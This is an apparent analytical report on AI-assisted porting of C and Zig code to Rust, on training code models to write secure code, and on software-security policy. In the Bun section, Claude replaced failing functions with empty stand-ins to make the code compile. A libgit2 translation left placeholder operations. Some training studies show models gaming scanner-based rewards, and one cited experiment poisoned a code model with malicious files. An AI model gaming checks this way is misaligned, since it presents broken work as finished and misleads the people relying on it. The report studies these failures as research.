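The variable `shown` refers to memory that `drop` releases, so the last line would be a use after free. A C compiler accepts the equivalent program, perhaps with a warning, and the error may go unnoticed until an unusual input triggers it. Rust's compiler rejects the program and reports the lines involved and that `name` is still in use. The model can then correct the mistake without a test for it.

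But a function that compiles can still return the wrong answer, because the compiler can't check what the program is meant to do. The third step, differential fuzzing, is meant to catch these errors. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs, usually to see whether any make it crash. Differential fuzzing runs two programs on each input and also compares their results. For an image library, the fuzzer might change the byte that gives a picture's width, then check whether the C and Rust versions still produce the same pixels.

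Logic bugs, in which a program breaks the rules it is supposed to follow, rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect, a problem described in Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). Porting partly solves this problem because the new program's output can be checked against the old program's. Comparing the two can't expose a mistake that both versions share, though.

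### Google's GIF library

Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company used AI to help rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images. A Taiwanese news report, *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026), puts the library at about 3,000 lines. Two Google engineers gave Gemini the C code and asked for a Rust version. They kept the names that other programs use to call the library, so that existing C programs could use the new version.

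Gemini's first attempt needed human corrections. Some concerned ownership, meaning which part of a program is responsible for a piece of memory and how long that memory must last. Programmers have to state this explicitly in Rust code, but not in C. Other corrections concerned the interface with C programs, where Rust's compiler can't check what the C code does.

Google then decoded more than 30 million real GIF files to confirm that the two versions rendered them identically, bit for bit. If those files were a random sample and the final version matched on all of them, then by a standard statistical rule the mismatch rate on similar files is below about 1 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. That is reassuring for ordinary users, but it is weaker evidence of security because an attacker will send a file unlike any in the sample.

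Fuzzing covers some of those stranger files. Over six days and 200 million rounds, it revealed two faults in the original C code. The decompression code handled a rare case wrongly, and an earlier patch had introduced an out-of-bounds write. Outside researchers later reported the out-of-bounds write, which is publicly listed as CVE-2026-26740. Google's servers already used the Rust version by then, so the flaw did not affect them.

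NVD's *CVE-2026-26740*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists denial of service, such as crashing a program, as something an attacker could cause, but does not mention a takeover. Debian's *CVE-2026-26740* lists three Debian operating system releases that still had the vulnerable C library, while the newest packages had a repaired one. Google has published its Rust version of the library as giflib-rs, but it protects only the people who switch to it.

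The Rust version ran about as fast as the C version. Google also shortened the longest delays by removing the sandboxes that had isolated image decoding from the rest of the system. The shorter delays make the port more attractive, but without a sandbox, a mistake in any `unsafe` code at the C interface could do more damage.

Giflib was close to an ideal case for this method because it is small, millions of test files exist, and each file decodes to one correct image. Even so, InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations need continuing human oversight.

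### What larger ports cost

Bun, a program for running JavaScript, is well over a hundred times as large. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes translating its 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. In Zig, as in C, programmers must free memory themselves, and Bun kept having use-after-free errors and memory leaks. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and makes Claude, the model that did the translation.

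Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then had Claude work out how long each piece of data must stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel on all 1,448 files. None of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which served as a task list. When Claude was told to get everything to compile, it began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, so Sumner had to change its instructions.

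Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without being translated. They made more than a million individual checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner adopted the new code once all the tests passed on six combinations of operating system and processor.

Other copies of Claude reviewed each change and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code called a C library function that would close a connection later, then freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would have used that memory and freed it again. The Rust compiler had accepted the code because it couldn't check what the C library would do.

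The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand. Assuming each engineer costs $250,000 a year, that would have cost $750,000, so AI cut the cost by more than three-quarters. It also cut the time by a factor of about 33, which probably mattered more, because a manual rewrite would have meant a year without new features or security fixes. Sumner says the team would never have accepted that.

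Even porting Bun by hand would cost only $1.40 per line, far below Wallach's estimate of $1,000. That estimate may include testing, certification and retraining, and much old software lacks a test suite like Bun's. So the Bun port doesn't show that AI has made rewriting thousands of times cheaper.

In a second large example, GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agents from TypeScript to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) puts the result at 800,000 lines, and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests. Sumner had replaced everything at once to avoid writing temporary code, whereas GitHub replaced one part at a time, connected the new Rust to the remaining TypeScript, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Even so, the project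 averaged about 55,000 lines of Rust a week.

TypeScript was already memory-safe, so this port didn't improve memory safety and is evidence only about the effort of switching languages. Toub writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents", although GitHub sells such agents and has a reason to say so. Easier switching also doesn't favour any particular language, since the tools that help a team leave C could also move a program from one safe language to another, or back to an unsafe one.

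### Research on translating C

Both ports had expert owners and extensive tests. Researchers are trying to make translation work for C programs that have neither. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), which aims to produce code that matches the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer's (DARPA, *TRACTOR*). Six teams started in June 2025. One of them, a group from four universities, received $5 million (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). Wallach, who manages the programme, said in early 2026 that it was too early to call any team a winner or a loser.

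The most detailed results come from Intel's team, whose tool tightly restricts the model (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026, *IDEAS for TRACTOR*). Ordinary software chooses which function or data structure to translate next and which other code to give the model. A setting at the top of every file makes the compiler reject any `unsafe` block. After each step, the tool can connect the new Rust to the remaining C and test the hybrid program to catch errors early.

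The table compares this tool with older research. It gives the percentage of programs or projects that each system translated successfully, before and after it could use error messages or test results to repair its work:

| Research | Material | Model | First result (%) | After feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUST-Bench, 2025 | 100 C projects | o1 | 15 | 37 |
| SafeTrans, 2026 | 2,653 C programs | GPT-4o | 54 | 80 |
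| Intel's IDEAS, 2026 | 80 small C projects | GPT-5.4 | 79 | 88 |
| Intel's IDEAS, 2026 | the same 80 projects | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 | 94 |

The CRUST-Bench figures come from *Translating C to Rust* (Larson, 2025), and the SafeTrans figures come from *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026). The systems translated different programs, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from better models. The Intel projects had only 150 to 3,000 lines each, although TRACTOR's evaluators chose them to include difficult uses of memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 99.4% of the individual tests, but five projects failed at least one. Some projects had only one test, so passing every test isn't always strong evidence that a translation is correct.

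Researchers have also reduced the amount of `unsafe` code. *C2SaferRust* uses a model to make C2Rust's output safer. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) reports fewer `unsafe` constructs than six earlier methods. Developers needed an average of 4.5 hours to finish the translations that failed some tests. Intel's tool leaves no `unsafe` code in the main translation, but programs that still have C parts need an `unsafe` layer to connect the two languages. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is inside `unsafe` blocks, mostly single lines that deal with C or C++ libraries.

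A translation without `unsafe` code can still be a bad one. Arvinte and Cornelius used their tool to translate a program of about 112,000 lines built on libgit2, a library for the version control system Git. They left out the existing tests to find out whether a developer could repair the resulting translation with little cost and effort. Every piece compiled within five attempts. Translating about 4,600 pieces at 55 cents each cost roughly $2,500, or about 2 cents per line.

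The finished program compiled but didn't work properly. The `git blame` command, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. In one place the new code checked whether two items were at the same address in memory instead of comparing their contents. Rust accepts both comparisons because both are memory-safe. Elsewhere the model had left placeholders in place of working file operations, as Claude had in Bun.

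Repairs took another $6.50 of AI use and eight hours of human work. Afterwards, a standard benchmark script ran without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own history. The repairs took very little money and labor, but those checks cover only part of the program.

A lack of tests may become less of an obstacle. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 small C libraries, at an average cost of $13 per library. The tests exercised an average of 88% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each decision. They guided the translations as well as tests written by experts did. However, none of the libraries had more than 3,500 lines, and tests based on an old program's behaviour will treat its mistakes as correct.

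### Changes in behaviour and new flaws

Even Bun's million checks missed 19 regressions, which are things that worked before the port and broke after it. Sumner has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` runs it during development but removes it from the released program. In one place that code updated a list of changed files, so a feature that refreshes web pages as they are being developed worked in Bun's development build but failed for some users of the released version.

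Another regression shows the benefit of Rust's bounds checks. The port carried over an old error that let the program write one item past the end of a list. A wrong number in the new code made the error easier to trigger, and real projects hit it. Bun's Zig version had been built without bounds checks on Mac and Linux, so the write would have gone through there. The Rust version stopped instead, which is inconvenient but much safer.

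People translating old code sometimes have to decide which behaviour they want. Wallach shows a C program with a buffer overflow that lets a long password overwrite the record of whether it was correct. Gemini's Rust translation accepts an entry of any length without overwriting anything, and exits if the user enters nothing. The translation is better because it isn't equivalent to the original. When an old program has no written specification, nobody may know which of its oddities other software depends on. Wallach therefore considers it harder to produce evidence of equivalence than to produce the translation.

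A rewrite can also bring new security flaws. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, now has Rust versions of basic commands such as `cp` and `rm`. According to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), Ubuntu's Rust tools drew 44 security advisories, none for memory errors. Volunteers began rewriting those commands long before code models existed, so AI isn't the main cause. New code in any language lacks the decades of corrections made to the old code.

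Farrukh and colleagues found that some classes of vulnerability persisted in the translated Rust. Differential fuzzing won't reveal a database command built by joining strings, for example, because the original and the translation behave the same way.

Rust's own safety guarantee also has gaps. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program, in entirely safe Rust, that reads memory after it has been freed. Such flaws are a minor argument against porting, because they affect only programs that contain an unusual construction, and one compiler fix protects every program later rebuilt with it.

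### Firmware, certification and maintenance

Embedded software is harder to move to a safer language. Firmware, the code that runs a device's hardware, often includes instructions for a particular chip. Arvinte and Cornelius point out that any direct call to the hardware rules out a fully safe translation. Some processors have no Rust compiler, or run without the operating system that Rust's standard library relies on.

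Google's *Bringing Rust to Pixel Baseband* (2026) shows how much preparation even a small addition can need. Google added a Rust component that reads DNS messages, which translate internet names into addresses, to the existing C and C++ firmware of its phones' modems. Before building it, the engineers tested whether Rust could do arithmetic, reserve memory and exchange data with the old code on that system. They also rejected the usual way of compiling Rust because adding more components later could have caused name clashes. This work would still be necessary if a model wrote the Rust code, though a model could help with it.

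Software for cars, aircraft and trains often has to be certified, which adds to the cost of rewriting it. Several companies offer Rust compilers that meet the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, and Wallach reports plans for similar approval in aviation and rail. Even with an approved compiler, the manufacturer still has to show that the translated program meets its requirements, and the evidence it gathered for the C version may not carry over. AI lowers the cost of translation, but not necessarily the cost of producing this evidence.

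Someone must also maintain the rewritten code. Curl, a widely used C program for transferring data, has had two AI-assisted rewrites in Rust in 2026, one of which reportedly cost $8,600. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), argues that writing the code once was never the hard part, and that curl is the product of many years of decisions and user feedback. A new version with no established maintainers may fall behind the original, which would give users little reason to switch.

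Stenberg also says that the rewrites were possible because models had trained on curl's code for years and curl has excellent documentation and thousands of tests. If so, prevalence in the training data can weaken lock-in, because models that have seen so much C can read it well enough to rewrite it in a safer language.

Bun's team made the Rust resemble the old Zig almost line by line so that anyone who understood the original could follow the translation, but this left more `unsafe` code to remove later. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird web browser project, on porting parts of its JavaScript engine. Kling chose what to port himself and started with parts that were fairly self-contained and well tested.

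In David's history of the typewriter, machines were easier to change than typists. Software may be moving toward a similar situation, as code models make code easy to convert while certificates, users' trust and maintainers' knowledge remain hard to replace.

### Rewriting old code or writing only new code in Rust

Most large projects keep their old C and write new code in Rust, which is less work than rewriting everything. Linux, Windows, Android and Git all do this, according to Botmonster Tech. Android's falling share of memory errors shows how well it can work. New code has no earlier version to match, so nobody has to prove that the two behave the same, and the maintainers can learn Rust gradually.

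The disadvantage is that old code disappears slowly. If a team replaces 5% of its remaining C each year during ordinary work, 60% remains after ten years. People also keep editing it. The out-of-bounds write in giflib came from a patch to an old library, so a rule requiring Rust only for new components wouldn't have prevented it.

Porting makes most sense for old code that attackers can reach. Wallach argues that parsers, the parts of a program that read files and messages from outside, should come first, and says they are arguably the source of 80% of catalogued vulnerabilities in C and C++. If parsers made up 10% of a program and contained 80% of its memory errors, rewriting them would remove eight times as many errors per line as rewriting code chosen at random. Parsers are also well suited to differential fuzzing, because they turn a file into a result that software can compare. Giflib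 and the component that Google added to its modems are both parsers.

Lower costs extend this list to larger and less exposed programs, but they don't justify porting everything. A C program that nobody edits and that never handles outside data gains little from a port, and any port carries some risk of breaking it. By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, leaving such a program in C isn't harmful lock-in. The case for leaving an exposed parser with good tests in C is much weaker, because a port that once took months may now take days.

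## What model and tool developers can change

Developers of models and coding tools can change what a model writes by default, which porting old programs to Rust does not do. They can edit the training corpus, add post-training, or guide and check the model while it works, all without waiting for public code to improve. Some of these methods raise the security pass rate mainly by producing code that no longer works, so the share of code that is both functional and secure is a better measure of success.

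### Editing the corpus

The simplest change is to delete insecure examples from the training data. When Improta and colleagues did this, security problems in the output fell by 45% and scores for working code hardly changed. Xia and Alalfi saw no loss of working code either, but too little of their models' output worked for the comparison to mean much.

Deleting insecure code depends on a scanner that can tell it from safe code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested two scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, on programs that models had written for three sets of Python tasks. In one set, SecEvalPlus, the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs. In another, RiskyPy, they flagged at least 80%, but its makers had chosen tasks that set off scanners, and the scanners also flagged many safe programs. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B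 wrote 53 working RiskyPy programs, of which 30 were insecure. Deleting the 40 flagged programs would leave 13, of which 6 are insecure. That would remove three-quarters of the code and lower the insecure share only from 57% to 46%.

Filtering should work better for a single recognisable pattern, such as a database query built by joining strings. In the illustrative model from the second section, with an amplification exponent of 2 and no outside push, the tipping point is an insecure share of 50%. A curator who starts at 80% can reach it by deleting three-quarters of the unsafe queries or by giving the safe ones four times as much weight. Converting three in eight of the unsafe queries to parameterised ones also brings the share to 50%, without losing any code. It also leaves some unsafe examples in the corpus, which may help a model recognise the flaw when it reviews code.

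The balancing experiment by Orlanski, Xiao and colleagues is still the best evidence on under-represented languages. It improved how well models wrote those languages but didn't test which languages the models chose. That choice may be easier to change in the coding tool. For example, a tool could automatically prompt the model to list suitable languages before it starts a new project, as Twist and colleagues did in their follow-up test.

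### Security fine-tuning

Security fine-tuning trains an existing model further on code selected for its security. SVEN (2023) used pairs of vulnerable functions and their fixes to train a prefix, a set of numbers that steers the model toward safe code, and left the model itself unchanged. *From Evaluation to Optimisation* (2026) reports that this approach raised the share of secure completions from 59.1% to 92.3% without reducing the share that worked. SafeCoder (2024) added security examples to the ordinary training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

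Later tests were less favourable. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method, SecCoderX, with SafeCoder and another method, ProSec, on three small open models. The table gives average scores on two benchmarks for one of these models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The combined score counts only secure programs, weighted by how well each one works.

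| Version | Security pass rate (%) | Working-code score (%) | Combined score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.6 | 57.3 | 32.5 |
| ProSec | 48.3 | 37.2 | 20.5 |
| SafeCoder | 43.7 | 40.4 | 20.2 |
| SecCoderX | 54.0 | 56.3 | 35.8 |

SecCoderX uses reinforcement learning. The model writes programs for a large set of tasks, and a second model checks each program for one specific weakness. The tasks have no functional tests, so the reward also favours programs that are close to the original model's answer in length and structure. This prevented most of the loss of working code. But much of the measured improvement was on CyberSecEval, which checks code against known insecure patterns. On CWEval, which attacks the programs, the combined score rose only from 32.9% to 34.3% for one model and fell slightly for one of the other two.

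The June 2026 review *SoK* also found mixed results when it tested versions of the larger Qwen2.5-14B. SafeCoder raised the functional-and-secure rate on BaxBench's web applications from 3.8% to 8.4%, but made almost no difference on CWEval. PurpCode, which uses reinforcement learning to teach security rules, lowered the CWEval rate from 41.2% to 30.3%, mainly because fewer programs worked.

### A reward for working and secure code

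A more direct approach is to test and attack each program during training, then reward the model for the result. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, did this with agents that add features to existing projects or build web applications. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model attempts the same task eight times.
2. Software runs functional tests and security tests on each attempt.
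3. An attempt scores −1 if it produces no code changes, −0.75 if the changes can't be applied, −0.5 if they fail both sets of tests, 0.5 if they work but are insecure, and 1 if they work and are secure.
4. The software subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary.
5. Training makes attempts with positive results more likely and attempts with negative results less likely.

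Suppose that of eight attempts, one produces nothing, three fail both sets of tests, three work but are insecure, and one is both working and secure. The average score is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.66. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the secure solution 1.51 and the working but insecure ones 0.76, so training reinforces the insecure solutions too, half as strongly. Now suppose all eight attempts work and two are secure. The secure ones get 1.73 and the insecure ones −0.58. The same reward therefore teaches a weak model mostly to write working code, and begins to discourage insecure code once most attempts work.

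If all eight attempts get the same score, the software has nothing to compare and discards the group. This gives the corpus some influence over post-training. If a model always writes working code but builds queries by joining strings 94% of the time, only 39% of groups will contain a safe query to learn from, and at 99%, only 8% will.

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on examples of planning, coding and testing for security, and then applied the reward. The share of new web applications that were both functional and secure rose from 18.5% to 33.9%, and the share that were functional, whether or not they were secure, rose from 33.7% to 51.0%. Fine-tuning alone had brought the functional-and-secure rate to 32.2%, so the reward added less than two percentage points. In existing projects, the two steps together raised the functional-and-secure rate only from 13.3%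 to 14.0%, a difference within the variation between runs.

They attribute part of this difference to the model earning the full reward in about 30% of attempts at web applications, compared with 15% of attempts in existing projects. For harder tasks, they instead give one copy of the model a hint about the likely flaw and train a second copy, without the hint, to match the first copy's next-token probabilities. The model can learn from this even when no attempt succeeds. This method raised the rate in existing projects to 15.3%.

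The security training did not make the model worse at ordinary programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a general test of fixing bugs, the original model solved 60.9% of tasks and the trained versions solved 63.4% to 65.0%.

### Training to satisfy a scanner

Expert-written attacks are expensive, so developers may be tempted to reward code that passes a scanner instead. A model can then learn to avoid the patterns that set off the scanner without removing the flaws. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, tested this with two small open models. Half of the reward came from functional tests and half from a security score, and only the method of producing the security score differed. Separate tests, which played no part in the reward, then measured the functional-and-secure rate:

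| Source of the security score | 3-billion-parameter model (%) | 7-billion-parameter model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8 | 57.1 |
| Model trained to score security | 29.5 | 54.5 |
| Both of these | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| FALCON | 49.3 | 68.7 |
| FALCON and static analyser | 57.3 | 70.9 |
| FALCON and trained scoring model | 52.0 | 77.3 |

With the smaller model, rewards from the static analyser or the scoring model kept rising while performance on the separate tests eventually fell. Combining the two rewards did not help, which suggests that adding a second imperfect check isn't enough if both checks use only the source code.

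FALCON, a system by Le and colleagues, tests new code by running it. A model writes scripts that attack the code, and FALCON records what happens, such as which commands the code runs and what it returns. It then applies fixed rules to detect signs of a successful attack. Judging what a program did is easier than predicting what it might do. GPT-5.2 judged 88% of recorded runs correctly, but only 61% of cases from the source code alone.

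FALCON can still miss a flaw that none of its scripts triggers, and Le and colleagues warn that reusing the same scripts may teach a model to resist only those attacks. A scanner can also fail, as Bandit did in a pilot test for *SecureCodeRL* (2026). It flagged none of the generated programs, so they all got full marks for security and the reward could not favour safer code.

### Standing instructions and project templates

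Tool developers can influence the model's default behaviour without retraining it by adding a security instruction to every request. This should have roughly the same mixed effects as the one-off reminders described earlier. Few projects supply their own instruction. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 instruction files for coding agents, of which only 14.8% mentioned security. A tool that included such an instruction by default would reach the other projects, and *SecureForge* (2026) describes a way to optimise the wording automatically.

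A secure project template supplies code for the model to build on. For example, it might include a database module that accepts only parameterised queries, a logging function that removes line breaks, and a login check that covers every page unless the programmer exempts one. Security then depends less on what the model has learned about each weakness, because the ordinary way to add a feature is already safe.

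The evidence for secure templates is indirect but encouraging. Agents copy safety checks from nearby code, and when a Python library required programmers to list the permitted signing methods, nearly every program listed them. *SoK* describes BaxBench applications that lacked the expected defence but still resisted the attack because the web framework cleaned up file paths or checked permissions. None of these results comes from giving agents the same task with and without a secure template, though that experiment would be simple to run.

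Templates also become outdated, and a project that has copied a template's code won't receive later corrections. Putting the safe functions in a shared library is better because maintainers can fix them for every project that installs updates.

### Scanners and reviewing models in the coding loop

A coding tool can also look for flaws before it accepts the model's code. Lunghi and colleagues ran the Semgrep scanner after each new line. When Semgrep raised an alert, the tool deleted the code from the flagged line onwards, added the alert to the prompt and let the model continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, this raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%, but the share that worked at all fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. Having the model criticise and revise its own code, without a scanner, worked nearly as well (63.5%) but generated more than ten times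 as much text. Neither approach significantly improved results for the two older Qwen models.

Another model produced the security ratings for RiskyPy. These ratings are uncertain, since even two human experts agreed on only 33 of 50 programs, but they are independent of the scanners and show how misleading a scanner's own results can be. Across three models and four ways of using the alerts, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the functional-and-secure rate rose significantly in only two.

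Models may also act on an alert that is wrong for the task. BaxBench requires each application to accept connections from outside its container, and Semgrep flags the setting that allows this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though they were prompted to put the task first. Many applications became unreachable as a result, and the share of DeepSeek's applications that were both functional and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Tool developers can reduce this problem by turning off rules that conflict with a project's requirements.

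Models that review code can go wrong in the same way. When *SoK* had GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini criticise and revise its CWEval programs, the share of working programs that were secure rose from 71% to 96%. But the share of programs that worked fell from 85% to 60%, so the functional-and-secure rate dropped slightly, from 60.5% to 57.1%. In one case the model switched to a better cipher mode, and the decryption code could no longer read the result. When the model instead had a file system and a shell, but no feedback about security, the functional-and-secure rate rose to 91.6%.

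Le and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback by having GPT-5.4-mini write CWEval programs and revise them over five rounds. The table shows the change in percentage points from the first round to the last:

| Feedback | Programs that the check rated secure | Functional-and-secure rate on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL, a static analyser | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A model reading the source code | +16.0 | no gain |
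| Security tests written by a model | +11.8 | −1.7 |

A model's approval of source code is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe. One reason is false alarms. When GPT-5.2 judged source code, it wrongly reported a flaw in about half of the safe cases. Model-written tests can be wrong too, because the model has to predict the correct result. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) pairs each security test with a functional one, so a program can't pass by dropping a required feature. For log injection, the functional test checks that an ordinary message such as "Hello, World!" still gets through.

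FALCON's gains were much smaller in real projects. In three coding agents working on SusVibes, it raised the share of tasks that met the benchmark's security criteria by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. With GPT-5.4, the share rose from 20% to 25%. The share of working solutions also rose slightly for every model.

Commercial tools usually leave the final decision to a person. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Claude Code Security, which Anthropic released as a research preview in February 2026. The tool checks each suspected flaw in several stages, rates its severity and its own confidence, and proposes a fix, but a person must approve the change. Human approval guards against harmful fixes, but reviewers need time to check them. CSIS adds that a tool that reads source code cannot easily determine whether attackers could exploit a flaw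 in the running system.

### What Anthropic reports

Security scores in a model's official documentation may not measure the safety of the code it writes by default. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic names five tests of cyber capabilities such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic names four of them again in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

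Those skills could help a model review code, but they don't guarantee that it will write secure code by default. *SoK* gave models questions about secure programming, and each averaged at least 86% on every set of rules. Their functional-and-secure rates were lower than those scores by 48 points on CWEval and 73 points on BaxBench. A better indicator of secure defaults would be each new model's functional-and-secure rate on ordinary requests that don't mention security.

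Anthropic's restrictions on cyber use also affect code review. Claude Opus 5 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which Claude Fable 5 did not. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's explanation that this lets professional and hobby programmers "produce more secure code". The change was useful because a review tool can't find flaws if its model refuses to look for them. The company still blocks such searches in compiled programs, where they are more often part of an attack.

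Preventing deliberate misuse doesn't necessarily prevent accidental flaws. *SecureForge* found that harmless requests were more likely than adversarial ones to produce vulnerable code. It suggests that safety training may have focused on malicious use.

### Weaknesses that training didn't cover

Developers can't write a test for every flaw, so security training is much more useful if it also helps with weaknesses it didn't include. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning tends to make models memorise specific fixes, but the results for SecureVibe are more hopeful. In 78 SusVibes tasks with weakness classes absent from its training, the version trained with hints raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure from 7.7% to 19.2%. Some of this gain came from better programming in general, since the share of solutions that worked rose from 20.5% to 38.5%.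 But the share of working solutions that were secure also rose, from 38% to 50%.

In BaxBench, the unfamiliar weaknesses were log injection, resource exhaustion and unsafe file uploads. Training with the reward raised the rate of functional and secure code on those tasks from 10.7% to 17.9%. Unsafe uploads closely resemble path traversal, which was in the training data, so these weaknesses were not all equally new to the model. In both benchmarks, the model still failed more than 80% of the tasks with unfamiliar weaknesses. The training evidently taught it something more general than a list of fixes, but didn't make it reliable on weaknesses missing from the training data.

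### The risk of uniform defaults

If a few companies set the defaults for most new code, one bad default could put the same flaw into a huge number of programs. An attacker who learned to exploit the flaw in one program could then attack many others. A default could also be safe when a company chooses it and become unsafe later, as can happen with a cryptographic algorithm.

Models already make similar mistakes without any coordination. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that the nine models behind the 331,000 C programs mentioned earlier made broadly the same errors, and attributes this to similar training data. In an experiment it describes, a few malicious files in the training data steered a code model toward insecure suggestions. Post-training can also spread defaults from one company's models to another's. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen on examples from GPT 5.6 Sol and MiniMax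 M2.7, and a model trained this way may inherit some of its teachers' mistakes.

If developers don't choose defaults, models may repeat mistakes from their training data rather than produce a healthy variety of code. A company that corrects a default improves new code for all its users at once, but the correction doesn't repair programs already published. This is another reason to keep security-sensitive choices in shared libraries where possible, even though a mistake in a shared library can also affect every program that uses it.

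Tool developers could have one company's model review code written by another's, which might catch mistakes that a reviewer from the same company would miss. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects. Of the 121 potential issues left after Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 100 were each found by only one model, and just one was found by all three. A second reviewer could therefore find many more issues, although some may not be exploitable. The test used existing projects, so it doesn't show whether models from different companies would catch each other's mistakes in newly written code. Researchers could test this by having each model review flawed and safe programs written by the others, and counting missed flaws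 and false alarms.

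## What governments and buyers can change

Model developers could already use many of the methods that make default code safer, but each would pay the full cost and receive only part of the benefit. Suppose training a model to write safer code would cost its developer $10 million, bring the developer $3 million in extra profit, and prevent $50 million of losses for other people. The developer might reasonably decide against the training because it would lose $7 million, even though the net benefit to everyone combined would be about $40 million.

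Most of the harm from insecure code falls on people who didn't write it. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), a guide by the US cybersecurity agency and its US and foreign partners, describes customers who spend heavily on installing security updates and responding to break-ins. Buyers also have trouble telling safe software from unsafe. A customer lookup that builds its query by joining strings looks identical in a sales demonstration to one that uses a parameterised query, so the company that took more care can't easily charge more.

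Moving a whole industry to safer habits is harder still, because competitors share the gains. A company that publishes a good Rust library for medical devices makes Rust more useful to its rivals, and a model developer that publishes safe examples improves everyone's future training data. CISA describes a similar problem in education. Employers with large C and C++ programs want graduates who know those languages, and universities respond to that demand, which makes it harder for memory-safe languages to gain ground.

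These incentives don't stop all investment, as Google's switch to safer languages in Android shows. But where the costs fall on others, governments and large buyers may have to supply the missing incentive, and their measures so far differ greatly in legal force:

| Measure | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance on memory-safe languages | Voluntary | Agencies renewed it in June 2025 |
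| US requirement for software suppliers to attest to secure development | Bound federal agencies | Rescinded in January 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Binding | In effect since 11 September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, design and maintenance duties | Binding | Start on 11 December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Binding through national laws | Covers products sold after 9 December 2026 |
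| US post-quantum deadlines for important federal systems | Bind federal agencies | End of 2030 and end of 2031 |
| US post-quantum rule for federal contractors | Proposal | Draft due by about 19 December 2026 |

### US guidance on memory safety

In their 2023 guide, the agencies ask software makers to publish a "memory safe roadmap", a plan for eliminating memory errors from their products. The plan should include dated phases and a date after which the company will write new code only in memory-safe languages. Setting that date limits future memory errors even if the old code stays, an approach that worked for Android. The agencies want a senior executive to sign the plan because they regard memory safety as a business decision that programmers can't make alone.

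"Back to the Building Blocks" (White House, February 2024) urged technology companies to adopt memory-safe languages and called for research into better ways to measure software security. The report created no legal duties.

The US government kept this advice after the change of administration, but softened it. In joint guidance with CISA, the NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency, again recommended memory-safe languages in June 2025, but asked organisations to consider whether adopting them was practical. The agencies said companies need not rewrite all their existing code, and suggested ways to make C and C++ safer where a switch isn't feasible.

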